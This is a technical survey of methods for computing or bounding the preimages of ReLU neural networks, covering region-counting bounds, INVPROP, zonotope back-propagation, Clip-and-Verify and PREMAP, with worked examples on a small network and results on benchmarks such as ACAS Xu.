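When a network has few inputs, most of the 2ⁿ patterns of on and off neurons cannot occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane, and the lines cut the plane into regions with one pattern each. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the 20th line crosses at most 19 others, which divide it into at most 20 segments. Each segment splits one region in two, so the 20th line adds at most 20 regions. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, although 20 neurons have 1,048,576 conceivable patterns.

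For m neurons in one layer and d inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). For 20 neurons and two inputs, this is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows:

| Inputs | Most regions with 20 neurons in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

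This formula does not hold for deeper networks. A neuron in a later layer switches along a line that bends wherever it meets the line of an earlier neuron, and a bent line can cross another line many times. For example, as a single input x goes from 0 to 1, the output of a layer that computes 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If ten such layers follow one another, each doubles the number of rises and falls, so 20 neurons produce 1,024 regions, compared with at most 21 in a single layer.

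Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, derived upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of linear regions that a deep ReLU network can have. The bounds are exact for networks with a single input. They also showed how to count the regions of a given network exactly by writing the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their results indicate that a deep network can have more regions than every one-layer network with the same number of neurons only if it has more neurons than inputs. Otherwise, a single layer can produce all 2ⁿ activation patterns of its n neurons.

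Ordinary networks stay far below these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions when the weights and biases are random. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, they proved that a large enough cube of inputs contains on average at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!

regions per unit of volume. The number of layers does not appear in this bound. T is a constant that depends on two conditions: the neurons' values must not change too steeply with the input, and the biases must not cluster too tightly around particular values. The theorem also requires continuous probability distributions for the weights and biases, and it excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional networks do.

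The reason is easiest to see along a straight line through the input space, where a new region begins only when some neuron switches. For one neuron to switch many times, its value has to cross zero repeatedly, which takes either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. The weights in the ten-layer example are designed to produce these repeated crossings, but random weights rarely produce them.

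Training could in principle violate the conditions, and Hanin and Rolnick do not prove that it won't, but they did test it. They used a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, which should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. They trained it to memorise random labels for random points, a task where having many regions helps, and the count rose by only a small constant factor.

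The number of inputs is the exponent in this bound, so the result helps much more for a controller with a few inputs than for an image classifier. For 300 neurons and five inputs, N⁵/5! is about 20 billion, far less than 2³⁰⁰. Yarbrough and colleagues listed far fewer regions than that, 39,835, for an ACAS Xu network. But a 96-neuron network with 784-pixel images as input has more inputs than neurons, so the theorem's bound is 2⁹⁶ regions per unit of volume, no better than the worst case.

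### Small domains and early removal

A smaller input domain also reduces the number of patterns. In the small network, let x₁ run from 0.6 to 0.8 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. Then h₁ and h₂ stay between 0.5 and 0.9, so both neurons are always on and only one pattern remains. Neurons that cannot switch within a domain are called stable. If a method can prove that all but k neurons are stable, it has at most 2ᵏ patterns to consider. Tracking ranges, as Thrun did, can prove that a neuron is stable. In deep layers the ranges are often too wide, so some stable neurons appear unstable. The analysis then takes longer, but its result is still correct.

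Katz and colleagues measured the effect of domain size on an ACAS Xu network. They took one input and checked whether the network's decision stayed the same when every coordinate could change by up to a distance δ. It did at all five distances they tried, but the proofs took very different times:

| δ | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

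A box ten times as wide took over 2,400 times as long.

Methods can also discard many impossible patterns at once. Suppose one neuron receives x₁ − 0.5 and another receives −x₁ − 0.5. The first is on only when x₁ is above 0.5 and the second only when x₁ is below −0.5, so they are never on together. In a network with 300 neurons, this alone rules out a quarter of all patterns, or 2²⁹⁸ of them. A method that tests for contradictions after fixing each neuron's state removes them all in one step. Katz and colleagues' solver fixes a neuron's state only when necessary, and in their tests of ACAS Xu properties it always had to fix far fewer than 300 neurons at once.

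When Hanin and Rolnick count regions, they avoid creating impossible patterns. They add neurons one at a time, starting from the first layer, and split a region only if the new neuron's input is positive at one corner and negative at another. This is quick in two dimensions but slows down in higher dimensions as the number of regions grows.

### The measured cost on a collision avoidance system

Even with few inputs, an exact preimage can be slow to compute. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* reports a test of Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on the networks of VCAS, a collision avoidance system that chooses among nine advisories about climbing and descending. On average, the method took 6,352 seconds (about 1 hour 46 minutes) and returned 131 polytopes.

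The exact method took 48 seconds per polytope in its answer, so the length of the answer can't explain the running time. Most of that time presumably went into pieces that turned out to be empty. On the same networks, PREMAP needed 12.8 seconds to cover 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes, so nearly all the time needed for an exact answer goes into the last tenth of the preimage. The comparison did not include newer exact tools such as Hyperlyve, which might narrow the gap. The researchers did not run the exact method on larger networks that control simulated vehicles because it could not handle networks of that size.

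### Predictors designed to have simple preimages

Hess and Feuerriegel avoid the search altogether by changing the predictor. Their model, TRIO, has a single numerical output, and its preimages follow directly from its parameters. It combines Q components, each with a centre c_r, a starting value β_r and a distance

d_r(x) = √((x − c_r)ᵀA_r(x − c_r)),

where the matrix A_r stretches the distance in some directions more than others. The output is the smallest value that any component gives:

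F(x) = min over r of [β_r + φ_r(d_r(x))].

Each φ_r is a continuous function that starts at 0 and increases without limit. It can be a simple power or a neural network constrained to be increasing.

To find all inputs with F(x) ≤ g, note that a minimum is at most g exactly when at least one of its components is. Component r is at most g when φ_r(d_r(x)) ≤ g − β_r. Because φ_r is increasing, this means that d_r(x) is at most the radius

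R_r(g) = φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r).

The inputs within this radius form an ellipsoid, a ball stretched along some directions. Components with β_r above g contribute no ellipsoid. The preimage of "at most g" is therefore exactly a union of at most Q ellipsoids, however complicated the functions φ_r are. Finding it requires solving one single-variable equation per component.

For example, suppose two components in the plane have centres (0, 0) and (3, 0) and starting values 0 and 1, and both use Euclidean distance and φ(d) = d². For g = 2, the radii are √2 ≈ 1.41 and 1, so the preimage is two separate discs. For g = 0.5, only the first component contributes, so the preimage is a single disc with a radius of about 0.71.

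Hess and Feuerriegel compared TRIO with PREMAP2, a faster successor to PREMAP, on a two-input test function whose low values lie in several separate regions. They measured overlap as the area shared by the computed and true sets, divided by the total area they cover together. TRIO reached an overlap of 0.96 in 0.01 seconds. PREMAP2 reached 0.79 after 117 seconds and only 0.80 after 228 seconds.

However, the two methods inverted different predictors. TRIO read off its own preimage, while PREMAP2 had to recover the preimage of a ReLU network with about the same number of parameters. PREMAP2 covered only 80% of that network's preimage, so most of its shortfall came from incomplete recovery rather than from the network's fit to the test function. An exact method might have closed the gap. The network had 85 hidden neurons and two inputs, so by Hanin and Rolnick's estimate it would have about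 3,600 regions. Hyperlyve has listed more than ten times as many in 8 seconds.

TRIO's simple geometry also has drawbacks. On a harder family of two-input functions, its overlap with the true set fell from 0.99 to 0.84 as the functions oscillated more, although ordinary networks of similar size did worse on the hardest ones. Another test, with five inputs, involved maximising renewable power without overloading an electricity grid. TRIO found each plan in 7 milliseconds, and every plan passed a simulation of the grid. Its plans delivered 109.5 megawatts on average, compared with 112 megawatts from slower optimisation through a smooth neural network, whose plans also passed.

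The number of components becomes a problem as the number of inputs grows. For functions of limited steepness on a bounded domain, Hess and Feuerriegel prove that the error can shrink in proportion to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d is the number of inputs. Halving this error bound takes four times as many components with two inputs, 32 times as many with five, and 2³⁰⁷² times as many for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A trained model may do better than the bound, but Hess and Feuerriegel tested at most five inputs.

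TRIO's single output also restricts its use for classification. With two classes, A and B, TRIO could learn B's score minus A's, and the preimage of A would be the inputs with F(x) ≤ 0. With more classes, A's score has to exceed several others at once, and the theorem does not cover comparisons between several TRIO outputs.

TRIO also does not give the preimage of an already trained network. An engineer could train TRIO to imitate that network. If the two outputs never differed by more than ε, the network's preimage of "at most g" would contain TRIO's preimage of "at most g − ε" and lie inside TRIO's preimage of "at most g + ε". But the engineer would first have to prove this bound for every input in the domain, which is itself a verification problem about the original network.

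## Sets guaranteed to contain the preimage

An exact preimage often contains far more detail than its user needs. An over-approximation is enough to prove that a controller never gives a dangerous command in some region, and it can be simple even when the preimage has thousands of pieces.

### Separating the preimage from sampled points

In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) used Craig interpolants, a tool from logic. If two statements P and Q cannot both be true, an interpolant is a third statement that follows from P, contradicts Q, and mentions only variables that P and Q share. Geometrically, it describes a set that contains every point satisfying P and no point satisfying Q.

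The method works backwards one layer at a time, starting from the target class. At each layer, P is the condition that the layer maps its input into the set already found for the next layer. Q lists the values that reach the layer when the network runs on a sample of inputs outside the class. The interpolant therefore contains every value that can lead to the class, so it is an over-approximation. It also excludes all the sampled values, which keeps it from becoming too loose as the method moves back through the layers.

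In the small network, suppose the sample for class A is the single point (0.2, 0.1), which the network classifies as B. At this point, h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.1 are the inputs to the hidden neurons. When A wins, z₁ + z₂ is at least 1, so at least one of the two neurons outputs 0.5 or more. The condition "h₁ ≥ 0.5 or h₂ ≥ 0.5" is therefore a valid interpolant. It covers an area of 2 in the input square, compared with 1.25 for the preimage. If the sample also included (0.4, 0.2), where A scores 0.8 and loses, this interpolant would fail because it includes that point (h₁ is 0.6), and the algorithm would need a tighter one.

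To find an interpolant, the algorithm separates examples of P from examples of Q with flat boundaries and then checks whether the resulting set meets both conditions everywhere. If the check finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the examples and tries again. The result is a union of polytopes, or of unbounded regions with flat sides. The same procedure can produce an under-approximation by over-approximating the inputs of all the other classes and taking the inputs that remain.

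Dathathri and colleagues first tested this on networks that classify points in a square by quadrant. For a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, they used 150 sampled points to enclose the region classified as the third quadrant in five polytopes. They also trained a network to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. In less than five minutes, they computed an over-approximation of "left" that was a union of two half-spaces. When they replaced the network with a rule that pushes left inside this set and right outside it, the rule still achieved a perfect score. This suggests a close fit in the states the cart visits, but it does not measure the fit elsewhere.

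A third network controlled a swimming robot with eight state variables. The aim was to build a monitor that receives only a noisy reading of the state and warns when the true state might lead to a large torque. Checking a reading against the over-approximation took 0.14 seconds on average and did not require reasoning about the whole network.

Checking each candidate interpolant is the slowest step, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. On the quadrant task, the total running time grew roughly linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with their width. Working layer by layer therefore makes deep networks manageable but not wide ones, and image classifiers often have thousands of neurons in a layer.

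### One half-space at a time

Kotha and colleagues choose the directions of the shape's sides in advance instead of searching for a suitable shape. Their algorithm, INVPROP ("inverse propagation"), takes a direction c and looks for a number b such that cᵀx ≥ b for every input x in the preimage. Each direction gives one half-space, and the intersection of the half-spaces contains the preimage. In two dimensions, c = (1, 0) gives a lower bound on x₁, c = (−1, 0) gives an upper bound, and c = (1, 1) gives a diagonal side.

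The best possible b is the answer to an optimisation problem:

minimise cᵀx over all x in D with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0.

The matrix H and vector d describe the desired scores. For class A in the small network, H = (−1, 1) and d = 0, so the condition is y_B − y_A ≤ 0. Any number below the true minimum also gives a valid but looser half-space. INVPROP can therefore replace the minimization with easier problems whose answers never exceed the true minimum.

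**A mixed-integer program.** The first version is exact. Suppose a neuron's input h lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Let δ be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The ReLU output z then satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force z to equal h when δ = 1 and 0 when δ = 0. Everything is now linear except that δ must be a whole number. Each unstable neuron adds one such variable, so the time needed can again grow exponentially.

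**A linear program.** If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, it can be eliminated, which leaves

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against h, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows two sides of the triangle, and the relaxation also allows every point inside. Enlarging the set of allowed values can only lower the minimum, so the half-space stays valid. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so tighter bounds on h make the relaxation more accurate. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron is stable and needs no triangle.

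**The dual.** Linear programming solvers are slow on large networks, and INVPROP would have to call one for every bound on every neuron. It uses the dual problem instead, which replaces the output constraint with a penalty:

minimise cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d) over all x in D, for a fixed γ ≥ 0.

For any input in the preimage, Hf(x) + d is at most 0, so the penalty term is also at most 0 when γ ≥ 0. The minimum of the new expression therefore cannot exceed the minimum of cᵀx over the preimage, whichever such γ is used. The algorithm can stop improving γ at any time and still have a valid bound.

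Kotha and colleagues derive a formula that computes a bound for the relaxed network in one backward pass through the layers. The formula has a second set of adjustable numbers, α, which set the slope of the lower line z ≥ αh for each unstable neuron. The line is valid for any α between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on α and γ together raises the bound and runs on the same graphics processors (GPUs) that train networks. With γ = 0, the output constraint drops out and the formula becomes ordinary bound propagation.

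In ordinary verification, the bounds on a neuron depend only on earlier layers, so one pass from input to output is enough. An output constraint makes them depend on later layers too, so computing them can take repeated passes. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a network that has one input x between −2 and 2 and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1). Suppose the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone allows the first neuron's input to be anything from −2 to 2, and the output constraint alone shows only that it is at most 1.02. Its true range under both constraints is 0 to 0.01, because a negative x gives an output below 1 and a non-negative x gives 2x + 1.

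INVPROP starts with bounds on every neuron that are quick to compute. It then tightens them from the last hidden layer back to the input, and repeats this as long as the half-spaces keep improving. The bounds on the neurons do not depend on a half-space's direction c, so the same bounds can be used for every direction.

### The calculation by hand

In the small network, the smallest x₁ for which A wins is 0, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Over the whole square, h₁ and h₂ both range from −2 to 2, so the triangles give z₁ ≤ h₁/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ h₂/2 + 1. Adding these gives y_A ≤ x₁ + 2. Since A needs a score of at least 1, it can win only where x₁ ≥ −1, which is true everywhere in the square. At (−1, 0), for instance, A's actual score is 0, but the triangles allow each neuron to output 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives the same result because the bounds have not changed.

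The upper half of the square, where x₂ ≥ 0, gives a better result. There h₁ runs from −1 to 2 and h₂ from −2 to 1, so the triangles give

y_A ≤ ⅔(h₁ + 1) + ⅓(h₂ + 2) = x₁ + x₂/3 + 4/3.

A can win only if the right-hand side is at least 1. Since x₂ is at most 1, this requires x₁ ≥ −2/3. The smaller box narrows the ranges of h₁ and h₂, which makes the triangles smaller, and the next round gives a better bound:

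| Round | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | New lower bound on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | −2 to 1 | −2/3 |
| 2 | −2/3 to 2 | −5/3 to 1 | −4/9 |
| 3 | −4/9 to 2 | −13/9 to 1 | −8/27 |

Each round multiplies the bound by 2/3, so it approaches the exact value of 0 without ever reaching it.

The multiplier γ gives the same first bound. The penalised expression x₁ + γ(1 − y_A) is at least (1 − γ)x₁ − γ(x₂ + 1)/3, by the inequality for y_A. For γ between 0 and 1, the minimum of this lower bound over the upper half is −1 + γ/3, which rises from −1 at γ = 0 to −2/3 at γ = 1. Beyond γ = 1, the coefficient of x₁ is negative, so the minimum moves to the opposite side of the box and the bound gets worse.

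The method in the table updates only the input box and recomputes the neurons' ranges from it. INVPROP also applies the output constraint directly to each neuron, which tightens the bounds faster. In the first round, the condition x₁ + x₂/3 ≥ −1/3 implies that h₁ = x₁ + x₂ is at least −1/3, whereas the shrunken box only gives −2/3. With such bounds on both neurons, the lower bound on x₁ is about −0.32 after one round and −0.10 after two. In the second round, the lower bound on h₁ becomes positive, which proves that the first neuron is on at every input in the upper half where A wins.

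### Why splitting is necessary

An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, but the preimage of A has a notch in its left side. The smallest convex enclosure must include the notch, so it is the rectangle x₁ ≥ 0, which has area 2. The approximation ratio, which is the volume of the enclosure divided by the volume of the preimage, is therefore at least 2/1.25 = 1.6. Solving the mixed-integer program exactly in every direction would not reduce the ratio below this.

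Splitting the domain removes this limit, because a union of convex sets need not be convex. If INVPROP encloses the preimage separately in the upper and lower halves, the best total area falls to 1.5 and the ratio to 1.2. Cutting instead at x₂ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 gives three strips, each containing a convex part of the preimage, so the best ratio is 1. In the middle strip, the hand calculation gives lower bounds on x₁ of −1/2, −1/6 and 1/18 in the first three rounds, which approach the exact value of 0.5.

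Kotha and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested INVPROP on a classifier that detects unfamiliar inputs. Splitting a two-dimensional domain into four reduced the ratio from 4.39 to 1.14, while the mixed-integer program without splitting reached only 1.47. This becomes impractical when there are many input coordinates, though, because cutting each of d coordinates once produces 2ᵈ boxes.

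The number of half-spaces needed also limits INVPROP. Enclosing a preimage in a box takes two half-spaces per input, or 6,144 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. That is feasible, but a rounder shape needs many more, and Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to struggle with shapes such as spheres. Repeatedly tightening the bounds on every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth, whereas ordinary bound propagation takes time proportional to the depth.

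### Searching only among the wrong answers

Output constraints are also useful for checking robustness, which does not require finding a preimage. A robustness check tests whether a network gives the same class for every input in a small box around an image. Let f(x) be the correct class's lead over its rival. A conventional verifier tries to show that f(x) is positive throughout the box. A verifier can instead assume that f(x) ≤ 0 and bound the neurons only for inputs where this holds. If no input in the box can satisfy the assumption, the network is robust.

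Suppose we want to prove that B wins everywhere in the box where x₁ runs from −1 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0 to 0.7. A's highest score there is 0.9, so the claim is true. But the triangles only give an upper bound of about 1.03 on A's score, which is too loose to prove it. A conventional verifier would then split the box.

Assuming that A wins makes the split unnecessary. The same triangles show that A can win only where 1.1x₁ + 0.7x₂ ≥ 0.66. Since x₂ is at most 0.7, x₁ must be above 0.15, and since x₁ is at most 0.2, x₂ must be above 0.62. In this smaller box, the second neuron is always off and the first outputs at most 0.9, so A cannot reach 1, which completes the proof.

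Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four networks that classify handwritten digits, using 50 images per network. DeepSRGR, an earlier tool, makes the same assumption but uses a linear programming solver. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time.

| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
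| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

INVPROP added five proofs to the 149 that α,β-CROWN found without it. The comparison with DeepSRGR mainly shows the value of avoiding the solver, although DeepSRGR verified one more image on the third network. DeepSRGR's times come from earlier experiments by its developers, who did not report a time limit. The other two tools had five minutes per image.

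A much larger test came from VNN-COMP 2023, an international competition for neural network verifiers. It used a modified version of the object detector YOLOv2, with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. α,β-CROWN answered 348 of the 464 robustness questions within four seconds each, without tightening any hidden layer. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 and ran out of time on the rest. With INVPROP applied to only the last two hidden layers, it proved six more and was faster on almost all of the 48. Output constraints can therefore work on a network of this size, although 62 of the difficult questions remained open.

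INVPROP fits into existing verifiers because the penalised expression, cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d), is itself the output of a neural network with an extra connection from the input directly to the last layer. A tool that can bound such a network can therefore bound the preimage. The documentation of auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, lists INVPROP among its supported algorithms.

### Carrying the constraint back through a shared cube

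*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, derives the input constraint differently. It represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is its centre, G is a matrix and every entry of β lies between −1 and 1. The possible values of β form a cube, often with more dimensions than the zonotope, so the zonotope is like a shadow of the cube.

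A linear layer changes c and G but leaves β alone. For a ReLU, the method uses a sloping line plus an error of limited size, and each error adds one new entry to β. By the end of the network, the enclosure of the outputs has the form

y = c_y + G₁β₁ + G₂β₂,

where β₁ contains the entries that describe the input and β₂ contains the errors. Since β₁ is the same in the input and output descriptions, a condition on the output can be rewritten as a condition on the input. If the unsafe outputs satisfy Ay ≤ b, every unsafe input satisfies

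AG₁β₁ ≤ b − Ac_y + |AG₂|1.

The last term adds up the absolute values in each row of AG₂. It allows for the worst possible errors, so the new set excludes no unsafe input. For the box worked by hand, this gives the same condition as the triangles, 1.1x₁ + 0.7x₂ ≥ 0.66.

The verifier keeps only the inputs that meet the condition, encloses them in a box and starts again. If the set becomes empty or its outputs no longer touch the unsafe region, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier looks for a real counterexample and splits the set. All these steps use matrix operations, so a GPU can process many sets at once.

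Enclosing the remainder exactly would require solving two linear programs per dimension. Koller and colleagues use a quick estimate instead. On 45 ACAS Xu questions, the estimate was almost as precise, with an average of 277.6 subproblems compared with 277.0 for exact bounds, and it reduced the average time from 823 seconds to one second.

Adding the shrinking step to the verifier reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652 and the longest running time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Shrinking also raised the share of questions solved from 80.8% to 89.2% on a set of sentence classifiers and from 40.0% to 81.1% on a set of image classifiers. The gain on the image classifiers came entirely from finding more counterexamples, as the number of proofs stayed at 18.

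Shrinking can also slow the verifier down. On networks with only two inputs, where splitting the box already works well, shrinking reduced the average number of subproblems by just 6%, from 117.6 to 110.8, and nearly doubled the average running time, from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds. The verifier matched the best competition results on four of eight benchmarks while running on a laptop, but α,β-CROWN solved at least as many questions on all eight.

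### Reusing bounds that the verifier already has

α,β-CROWN now has a cheaper way to shrink its input boxes. Whenever a verifier bounds a subproblem, it produces a linear function that lies below the network's output. If the function is positive in only part of the box, most verifiers discard it and split the whole box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, keep it and remove the part that it has already proved safe.

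One version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box one coordinate at a time, using the same arithmetic that gave x₁ > 0.15 and x₂ > 0.62 above. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear functions over the smaller box, which tightens the hidden neurons' bounds. In one network, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to propagate the bounds through all the layers again.

The other version, complete clipping, applies the constraint to selected neurons directly, as INVPROP does. With a single constraint, the algorithm searches over one multiplier per neuron. As the multiplier grows, the bound rises and then falls in straight segments. The slope can change only where some input's coefficient changes sign, as it did at γ = 1 in the hand calculation, so the algorithm sorts these points and finds the peak exactly, without gradient ascent. With several constraints, it adjusts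 one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten steps took 2.47 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input domain:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million (115 s) | 92.4 million (99 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
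| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million (281 s) | 3.1 million (151 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.7 million (1,194 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the questions solved. Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on the last benchmark the extra work on each one took more time than it saved. Clipping increased the number of properties proved by one on ACAS Xu and by none on the other two benchmarks.

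The gains were larger on harder tasks. For one model of a small drone, proving that the controller was stable took more than three days without clipping, about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region of states was larger, only complete clipping finished within three days. On image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN splits neurons rather than inputs, complete clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another. The version of α,β-CROWN that won VNN-COMP 2025 included Clip-and-Verify.

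### Bounding from both sides at once

INVPROP and these clipping methods use only one side of the relaxation, the most favourable score that the wanted class could get. The least favourable score provides a guarantee in the other direction. In the upper half of the small network's square, the lines z₁ ≥ ⅔h₁ and z₂ ≥ ⅓h₂ are also valid, so A's score lies between two parallel planes:

x₁ + x₂/3 ≤ y_A ≤ x₁ + x₂/3 + 4/3.

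A can win only where the upper plane reaches 1, so this region over-approximates the preimage. Its area is 1.5. A certainly wins where the lower plane reaches 1, so that region is an under-approximation, with an area of about 0.17. The exact area in this half is 0.625.

Albool and Shoukry use both planes in their method for networks with polynomial activations. In each region, the method alternates between bounding the output and working backwards from the wanted outputs to narrow the neurons' ranges. If the region remains undecided, the method splits it where the estimated reduction in the gap between the planes is largest. It can also restrict several neurons at once. Dividing the ranges of p neurons into three parts each would produce 3ᵖ regions, but the method nests the restrictions so that there are at most 2p + 1. For ten neurons, this gives at most 21 regions instead of 59,049.

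## Sets guaranteed to lie inside the preimage

In the upper half of the square, A wins on an area of 0.625, but the lower of the two planes proves this for only 0.17. Much of the loss comes from the lines used to derive that plane, z₁ ≥ ⅔h₁ and z₂ ≥ ⅓h₂. The lines z₁ ≥ h₁ and z₂ ≥ h₂ are just as valid, and summing them gives y_A ≥ 2x₁. This proves that A wins wherever x₁ ≥ 0.5, a region with an area of 0.5 in the upper half. PREMAP searches for good lines automatically, then divides the domain wherever the result is still poor.

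### A polytope from linear bounds

The network predicts a class when that class's score is higher than every other class's score, so PREMAP adds a linear layer that computes these differences in score and then bounds them. Like INVPROP, it bounds the output of each unstable neuron from above by the top side of the triangle and from below by a line αh with an adjustable slope α.

Working backwards from a lead to the input, PREMAP substitutes the lower line where a neuron's output increases the lead and the upper line where it reduces the lead. This gives a linear function that never exceeds the lead anywhere in the region:

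g_i(x) ≥ a_iᵀx + b_i,

where g_i is the lead over rival i. If the right-hand side is at least 0 for every rival, the class certainly wins. These inequalities, together with the walls of the region, define a polytope inside the preimage. Exchanging the roles of the two lines gives linear functions that never fall below the leads, and therefore a polytope that contains the preimage.

In the parking task, Zhang and colleagues first bounded lot 1's lead over lot 3 between 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 and −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18. Along the left edge of the map, where x₁ = 0, lot 1 is therefore guaranteed to lead lot 3 when x₂ is below 0.63 and to trail it when x₂ is above 1.18. The painted line is at x₂ = 1, so both bounds are valid but loose.

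### Tuning the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid polytope, but some polytopes are much larger than others. For class A in the small network, the lower bound on the lead is α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ − 1. Over the whole square, different slopes give these results:

| Slopes α₁ and α₂ | Where A provably wins | Area | Share of the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.67 | 53% |
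| 1 and 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | x₁ ≥ 1 | 0 | 0% |

PREMAP tunes these slopes to maximise the volume of the polytope. An ordinary verifier tunes them to raise the bound's lowest value over the region, which would give the wrong slopes here. With both slopes at 1, the bound 2x₁ − 1 falls to −3 at the left edge of the square. Setting both slopes to 0 raises the lowest value to −1, but the bound is then −1 everywhere and doesn't prove that A wins anywhere.

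The method estimates the volume by sampling points in the region and counting those inside the polytope. This count can't guide gradient ascent, because a small change in a slope usually leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth score. Each sampled point contributes σ(m), where m is the smallest of the lower bounds on the leads at that point and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The contribution is close to 1 deep inside the polytope, 0.5 on its boundary and close to 0 far outside. With both slopes at 1, the point (0.4, 0) has m = −0.2 and contributes 0.45, so its closeness to the boundary can guide the search.

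The smallest of several numbers also has a kink wherever two of them are equal. PREMAP smooths it with

−log(e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m_K)),

which is never above the smallest m_i and falls short of it by at most log K. For the three leads in the parking task, the difference is at most 1.1.

The smooth score is a poor estimate of volume, but it can rank choices of slopes correctly. In the small network, its average over the square is 0.27 for slopes 0 and 0, 0.29 for slopes 1 and 0, and 0.32 for slopes 1 and 1. The polytopes for these slopes fill 0%, 12.5% and 25% of the square. The score only guides the search, so a bad score could lead to a small polytope but not to one that extends outside the preimage.

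### Choosing what to split

A single polytope rarely fits a preimage well, so PREMAP divides the domain and computes a polytope for each region. The regions don't overlap, so neither do the polytopes, and their volumes can be added. At each step, PREMAP estimates how much of the preimage is uncovered in each region and splits the region with the largest uncovered volume.

The method can split a region in two ways. Input splitting cuts a box in half along one input coordinate. ReLU splitting divides a region according to whether a chosen unstable neuron is on or off. Within each part, that neuron's output is a known linear function of its input, so its relaxation error disappears.

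For class A, splitting the square on the first neuron raises coverage from 80% to 90%. Where the neuron is off, the network outputs A only if h₂ ≥ 1, and the bound gives this triangle exactly. Where the neuron is on, the polytope has an area of 0.875, while the region classified as A has an area of 1. Only this side still has a gap, so PREMAP splits it on the second neuron and reaches 100% coverage with three polytopes.

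Input splitting starts more slowly in this example. Cutting the square in half along either x₁ or x₂ leaves coverage at 80%, whichever slopes PREMAP chooses. But if the first cut is at x₂ = 0, further cuts at x₂ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5 raise coverage to 90% and then 100%. The slopes need to be 1 and 1 in the two inner strips, 1 and 0 in the top strip, and 0 and 1 in the bottom strip. The polytopes are then exact, even though both neurons stay unstable in all four strips.

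Comparing volumes alone would not settle the first cut, because both options give the same volume. In practice, early polytopes are often empty, which causes the same problem. PREMAP tries a cut along every input and compares the smooth scores. Here the score is higher for x₂ (0.39) than for x₁ (0.38), so PREMAP chooses the cut that leads to the four strips. Across three control tasks, this rule needed on average 44% fewer polytopes and 51% less time than Zhang and colleagues' earlier rule, which compared volumes.

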